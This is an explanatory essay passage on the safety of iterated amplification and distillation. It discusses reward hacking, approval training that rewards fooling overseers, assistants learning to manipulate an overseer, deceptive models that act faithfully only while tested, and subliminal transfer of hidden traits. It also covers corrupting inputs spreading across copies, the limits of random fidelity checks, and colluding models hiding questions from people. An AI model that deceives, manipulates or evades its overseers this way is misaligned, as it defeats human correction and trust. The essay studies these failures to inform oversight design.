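Penalising the model for moving away from its starting point did not measurably improve the gold score at a given distance. Collecting fresh human feedback and retraining the reward model slows the problem, but according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), each repetition helps less than the one before.

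A hurried overseer can mistake the result for progress. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal model whose proxy reward rose during training. On 320 new questions, 141 answers went from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right, so accuracy fell by 43 percentage points. The answers also grew by 86 words on average and contained more citations and legal jargon.

A flawed reward doesn't always cause this. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward that is too high by the same amount for every answer still ranks the answers correctly, so optimising it does no harm. Optimisation causes harm when the reward's errors favour the answers that it tends to find.

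*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) compares a version of iterated amplification that imitates the amplified process with one that maximises its approval. With unlimited training on all possible questions, the imitation version converges on HCH, the ideal tree of people consulting people. The approval version generally converges on a tree that also contains models, each of which maximises the approval of an overseer who consults an earlier model of the same kind. It is hard to guarantee anything about such a tree, and training directly rewards a model for fooling the overseer.

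The approval version can also be more useful, because people often recognise good ideas they couldn't have produced. Hubinger notes that it can converge on HCH if the overseer decides on an answer before seeing the model's, and approval measures how close the two are. But this removes the advantage of using approval, because training no longer rewards the model for improving on the overseer's answer.

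Imitation can also introduce this kind of pressure if the overseer selects among answers. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, gives an example in *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*. An overseer runs several assistants on a planning question and stops as soon as one offers a plan the overseer likes. The next predictor learns to produce likeable plans quickly, and Armstrong expects a few more rounds could make the assistants very good at manipulating the overseer. If the overseer picks the most appealing of ten plans in each round and distillation is exact, four rounds amount to picking the most appealing of 10,000.

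*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that a system is more likely to exploit a helper model if that model supplies its training signal. It mentions iterated amplification as a case where the designer might be able to control the pressure to exploit the helper and steer the system away from inputs that do so.

### Good predictions for other reasons

Hubinger separates two questions that apply to both versions. Outer alignment concerns whether the training objective is a good one to pursue, and inner alignment concerns whether the trained model pursues it. A model with an unrelated goal might predict verdicts accurately to keep the designer from changing it, and it would then pass every test of fidelity for as long as it expected to be tested.

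Models can also acquire traits that no reader would find in their training data. Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers instruct a teacher model to be obsessed with cats and have it continue lists of random numbers. They filter out every response that contains anything but numbers, then train a student model on the rest. The student sometimes names the cat as its favourite animal.

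Cloud and colleagues found that the student largely had to share the teacher's base model. According to their theory, this is because when two models start from the same weights, training one to match the other's outputs on any subject also tends to make it more like the other in general.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) later tested how strict this condition is in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They trained many small students on number lists and compared them with students whose teachers had no special preference. The table gives the share of students that favoured their teacher's favourite animal more than every comparison student did, and the typical increase among them.

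| Teacher and student | Share of students | Median increase |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order of training data | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

A shared starting point therefore isn't necessary, but transfer is much weaker and rarer without it. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen student and a Llama student trained on the same numbers from another Qwen model. The Qwen student named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers, while the Llama student did so in a few percent. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction. Ordinary text seems to carry traits between model families more easily than numbers do.

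The effect also depends on how the student trains and on the instructions it receives. Nief and colleagues taught a model to prefer wolves. The model named wolves in 8.9% of answers before training. After training, it named them in 50.4% of answers when the test used the same standing instructions as training, and in 12.9% without them. They saw the effect only when training adjusted a small add-on to the model (a LoRA adapter), and not when it adjusted all the weights. Tang and colleagues, however, found transfer in a 160-million-parameter model when training adjusted all the weights.

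Abilities can transfer too. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student became better at counting letters by training on a skilled teacher's answers to unrelated requests. A student with a different base model didn't improve.

In iterated amplification, each new predictor is likely to start from the same base model as the assistants, which is the condition for strong transfer. An overseer who read every verdict and removed anything objectionable could still miss a trait that the text doesn't show. The problem also arises in on-policy distillation, where the teacher only grades the student's own text. Tang and colleagues found that this method transferred preferences more consistently than training on number lists did. But these experiments used a single teacher, whereas in iterated amplification a person combines the assistants' answers, which may dilute any trait the assistants have.

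In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) followed a preference for owls through ten generations of students, each trained only on numbers generated by the previous model. The first teacher mentioned owls in every answer about animals. The rate fell to 55.6% in the first student and 21.1% in the tenth, losing about a tenth of its value with each generation after the first. The researchers picked two of their three chains because the teachers produced plenty of usable data, so a typical chain may lose the trait sooner.

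### One corrupted copy among many

A predictor that is faithful on ordinary questions might still work against its task after reading a particular text. A misleading philosophical argument or a blackmail threat could have this effect on a person, and a string of words that happens to trigger bad behaviour could have it on a model. An assistant corrupted this way can repeat the text in its subanswer and so corrupt whoever reads it. Voting among identical copies gives little protection, because the text will probably affect them all in the same way.

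William Saunders, who worked with Evans on the 2019 projects report, explained in 2018 that the danger depends on how much the overseer reads. A high-bandwidth overseer has between 15 minutes and a day to read a question and can look at as much material as that time allows. A low-bandwidth overseer sees only a tiny piece of the material and passes the rest to other copies without looking at it.

Christiano guessed that an overseer with 10⁸ possible inputs would probably be safe and one with 10³⁰ probably wouldn't. With a 10,000-word vocabulary, these input counts correspond to phrases of two words and about seven words. At one second per input, one person would need about 14 years of full-time work to check all 10⁸, so a team could do it, but no team could check all 10³⁰.

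The drawback is that the overseer can no longer use much of what people know but can't explain. For example, a translator who sees only two words at a time translates badly. Christiano suggested that copies could still recognise a cat in a picture by breaking the claim down into smaller ones, such as that the cat has pointed ears, that two lines meet at a certain angle to form the point, and so on down to single pixels. Saunders concluded that people would first have to work out explicit rules of reasoning, and that the system would learn those rules rather than really learn to reason from people. He became more nervous about whether the approach would work, and his explanation won $2,000 in Christiano's contest.

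Another prize-winner, Eric Langlois, doubted that narrow inputs would make the whole system secure. Collections of very simple steps can often run any program, so an attacker might write an input that works as a program, which the copies carry out together without any of them seeing anything harmful. Saunders added that overseers with narrow views might also find it harder to notice such an attack. Low-bandwidth oversight still rests on arguments of this kind and on Christiano's guesses about safe sizes. Hubinger thought it unlikely that such a system could compete with ordinary AI.

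### The objections of Yudkowsky and Armstrong

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accepted in 2018 that an exact imitation of a well-meaning person would be as safe as the person, but objected that an inexact one may not be, depending on how it differs. A copy that reasons like the person but slightly less well is probably safe. A copy whose outputs are close to the person's by some numerical measure may not be, because small, well-chosen changes can do great harm. If people can't tell the copy from the person, it could still have any fault that they can't detect. Two predictors with the same δ can differ in which of these kinds of error they make.

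He also argued that imitating someone exactly takes more ability than outperforming them. Beating the nineteenth-century Go master Shusaku is easier than imitating his play so well that no scholar could tell the difference. A model that could imitate people precisely enough would therefore already be powerful, and the designer would need some other way to make it safe.

Christiano agreed that perfect imitation isn't plausible and said his approach doesn't depend on it. In his view, a system becomes misaligned because something in its training or operation pushes it towards harmful ends. He wanted to start with weak agents free of such pressures and combine them without adding any. The resulting predictors would make many mistakes, but being less capable shouldn't make them hostile.

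Yudkowsky gave an example of how hard it is to rule out hidden aims. A designer can easily check that a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but can't easily check that it isn't also doing something else, such as using the computer's memory to send phone signals. Christiano proposed two defences. In the first, which he called informed oversight, a stronger overseer with insight into the model's workings would recognise harmful side effects. In the second, someone would search for situations in which the model behaves especially badly. He considered both hard problems, and said that if either informed oversight or reliability proved impossible, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed.

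Armstrong objects to the phrase "preserving alignment" because an AI is aligned for certain tasks and with certain powers. A spam filter, for example, is harmless as long as it can't influence which messages people send. A designer may be able to ensure that the next predictor is also aligned on the current predictor's tasks, with the same options. But the next predictor takes on larger tasks with wider options, and Armstrong sees no reason why alignment on the old tasks should carry over.

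An assistant may also lack the context to know whether its part of the work is harmless. For example, to judge whether killing a pigeon is acceptable, it would need to know if the bird is a common city pigeon or the last male of its species. Sending the full context to every assistant would defeat the purpose of splitting the task.

Christiano answered that he defines an aligned agent as one that takes no unaligned actions and also assesses more powerful successors in a way that passes on both properties. Armstrong accepted that this definition carries over from one round to the next, but found it much less intuitive. He expected any such definition would probably be too narrow to be useful or already have to contain everything people value.

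The disagreement is largely about corrigibility. Christiano thinks a corrigible model doesn't need to know what people value. It can guess wrong about what a user wants, as long as it treats the guess as provisional and does nothing irreversible. If corrigibility is simpler to learn than human values and tolerates more errors, an imperfectly distilled model could still be corrigible. Armstrong doubts that anyone can define corrigibility without a full account of human values.

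### What adversarial training and inspection have shown

In adversarial training, someone searches for inputs that make a model fail and then trains the model on them. AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), an interview, discusses an attempt to do this when no program can define what counts as a failure. Ziegler's team at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wanted a model to continue stories without anyone getting injured. After adversarial training, people using a search tool could still find failures, but it took them 26 minutes instead of 13.

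Some failures depend on inputs that a searcher can't produce, such as a real opportunity to seize power. In relaxed adversarial training, the searcher only has to describe a class of inputs, and the amplified process then estimates how likely the predictor is to behave catastrophically on them. Hubinger would train the predictor to reduce that estimate while it learns to imitate the amplified process. This could steer the predictor away from deception before it develops, whereas an overseer who checks only occasionally may check after the predictor has learned to hide its deception. But constant training against the check may also produce a predictor whose inner workings merely look harmless.

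Hubinger therefore wants the overseer to check a simpler condition that rules out deception, such as myopia. A myopic model chooses its answer by a fixed standard, such as closeness to HCH, rather than by the answer's effects on the world. The check would also be easier if the overseer could look back through saved versions of the model. With 1,000 versions, the overseer could find where a fault first appeared in about ten inspections, if the fault persisted.

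Experiments on subliminal learning show that inspecting a model's internals can reveal a preference that behavioural tests miss. When Vo and colleagues removed the standard instructions, their tenth-generation students never mentioned owls, but a probe of the students' internal activity still found a shift in the owl direction on every prompt. When the researchers added one student's shift to the untreated base model, that model began to mention owls even without the instructions.

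The researchers knew what they were looking for, and they built the probe from other teachers with the same preference. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) comes closer to what an overseer would need. It identifies hidden traits without the training data, by comparing the change in the student's weights with directions that correspond to words. But it looks for traits that a word can name, and a tendency to underrate flood risk in tunnels may not have such a direction. The student's hidden trait may also differ from the teacher's. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students often pick up related traits, which a test for the original trait alone can miss.

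### The cost of random checks

A designer without a trustworthy probe can draw questions at random, run the amplified process on each and compare its verdicts with the predictor's. If the true error rate is δ, the chance of finding no failures in n checks is (1 − δ)ⁿ, which is about e^(−δn). This falls to 5% when δn is about 3. A designer who finds no failures in n checks can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that

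δ < 3/n.

Showing that δ is below 0.001 takes about 3,000 slow verdicts with no failures. At five hours each, that is 15,000 hours per round, or seven and a half years of full-time work. One failure raises the number of verdicts needed to about 4,750.

Even that may not be enough, because errors accumulate over rounds. In the earlier example with three subquestions and six rounds, the accumulated error can reach 364δ. To keep it below 1%, the designer would have to show that δ is below about 0.003% in every round. Showing this takes about 109,000 verdicts, or 273 years of work, per round.

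The limit also applies only to the average over the questions the designer samples. If tunnels make up 1% of them, 3,000 checks include about 30 tunnels. Thirty checks without a failure show only that the error rate on tunnels is below about 10%. If the amplified process's verdicts vary at random 1% of the time, even a perfect predictor will seem to fail about 30 times in 3,000 checks.

More efficient sampling can help with part of the problem. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates how often a model gives a harmful response to a particular request. The researchers alter the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version, sample from it, and correct for the difference. If the unsafe version is 100 times as likely as the original to give a certain harmful response, each occurrence counts as one hundredth. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer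 samples than ordinary testing and could estimate a risk of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples. But it starts from a known request, so the designer still has to find the questions on which the predictor fails.

### The error that a fidelity test misses

Comparing a predictor with its own amplified process measures only δ. Suppose the first predictor learns to underestimate the cost of tunnels by 40%. The second overseer asks it about tunnels and therefore judges them too favourably, and the second predictor learns to reproduce that verdict perfectly. A fidelity test of the second predictor will then find no failures in 3,000 checks or in 3 million, because the verdicts it checks against contain the same mistake.

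In the six-round example with δ at 0.1%, the test gives the same reassuring result in every round while the bound on accumulated error rises to 36.4%. One entry in Christiano's contest called this hidden error amplification. The entrant argued that voting removes errors that a sound copy can recognise, but only keeps each model close to its immediate predecessor. Over many rounds, tiny unnoticed changes may add up to a large difference from the original model.

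An outside standard can reveal the inherited error. The most direct standard is an answer that people work out without the model's help. A designer can also run a partial check by unfolding the decomposition, so that people replace the assistants for one or more levels. The table uses the transit tree, with ten subquestions at each point and seven rounds of training, and assumes ten minutes per human step.

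| Levels at which people replace the assistants | Human steps per question | Hours for 3,000 questions | Rounds whose errors the check can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 500 | Round 7 |
| One | 11 | 5,500 | Rounds 6 and 7 |
| Two | 111 | 55,500 | Rounds 5 to 7 |
| All six | 1,111,111 | 556 million | All |

The easiest check covers only the newest errors, and the earliest errors, which later rounds can multiply most, are the hardest to find this way. It makes more sense to test the early predictors thoroughly before building on them, while people can still answer those questions alone. This catches mistakes about single bus stops, but not mistakes that appear only when a later overseer asks an early predictor a question unlike those it was trained on.

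Testing the predictor on questions with known answers takes less work. A designer could ask for the cost of a finished tunnel, or for a forecast that can soon be checked, and compare the answer with the actual result. The predictor must not have seen the result in training, or it may just reproduce it. Such questions can reveal the 40% error on tunnel costs, but they can't show whether the predictor gives the right weight to passengers in poor districts, because no record contains the correct answer.

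### Searching where a fault is likely

Hubinger's *A Concrete Proposal for Adversarial IDA* would direct human effort where it is most likely to find errors. It trains a second model, the adversary, to predict how good the main model's answer to any question will be. In the basic version, each question splits into two subquestions, and the adversary scores the main model's likely answer to each. The procedure then usually splits the subquestion with the worse predicted answer further, consulting people where needed, while the main model answers the other directly. The choice is partly random, so the apparently safer subquestion sometimes gets checked too. Both models learn from the results.

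The adversary can also help an overseer trace a suspicious verdict. With a perfect adversary, the overseer follows only the faulty branch of the transit tree, which takes seven human steps. Checking 3,000 verdicts this way would take 3,500 hours instead of 556 million. But the adversary has to be right at every level. If it has an 80% chance of picking the faulty branch each time, it follows the fault through all six choices in only 26% of cases.

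Shah suggested letting the procedure check both subquestions, one or neither, depending on how confident the adversary is in the model's answers. That would save human effort on easy questions, but it would make the outcome depend more on the adversary's judgment. The 3/n rule doesn't apply to this search, because the adversary doesn't choose questions at random. If the search finds no errors, the predictor may be sound, or the adversary may be missing the same errors the predictor makes.

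Hubinger presented the scheme as a design, without experiments, and listed several ways it could fail. One of the two models could become much stronger than the other. If both had aims of their own, they could cooperate to keep people from ever seeing a particular question. Even an honest adversary may be unable to find some faults in practice, just as nobody can feasibly factor a well-chosen 2,048-bit product of two primes, although anyone given the factors can check them with one multiplication.
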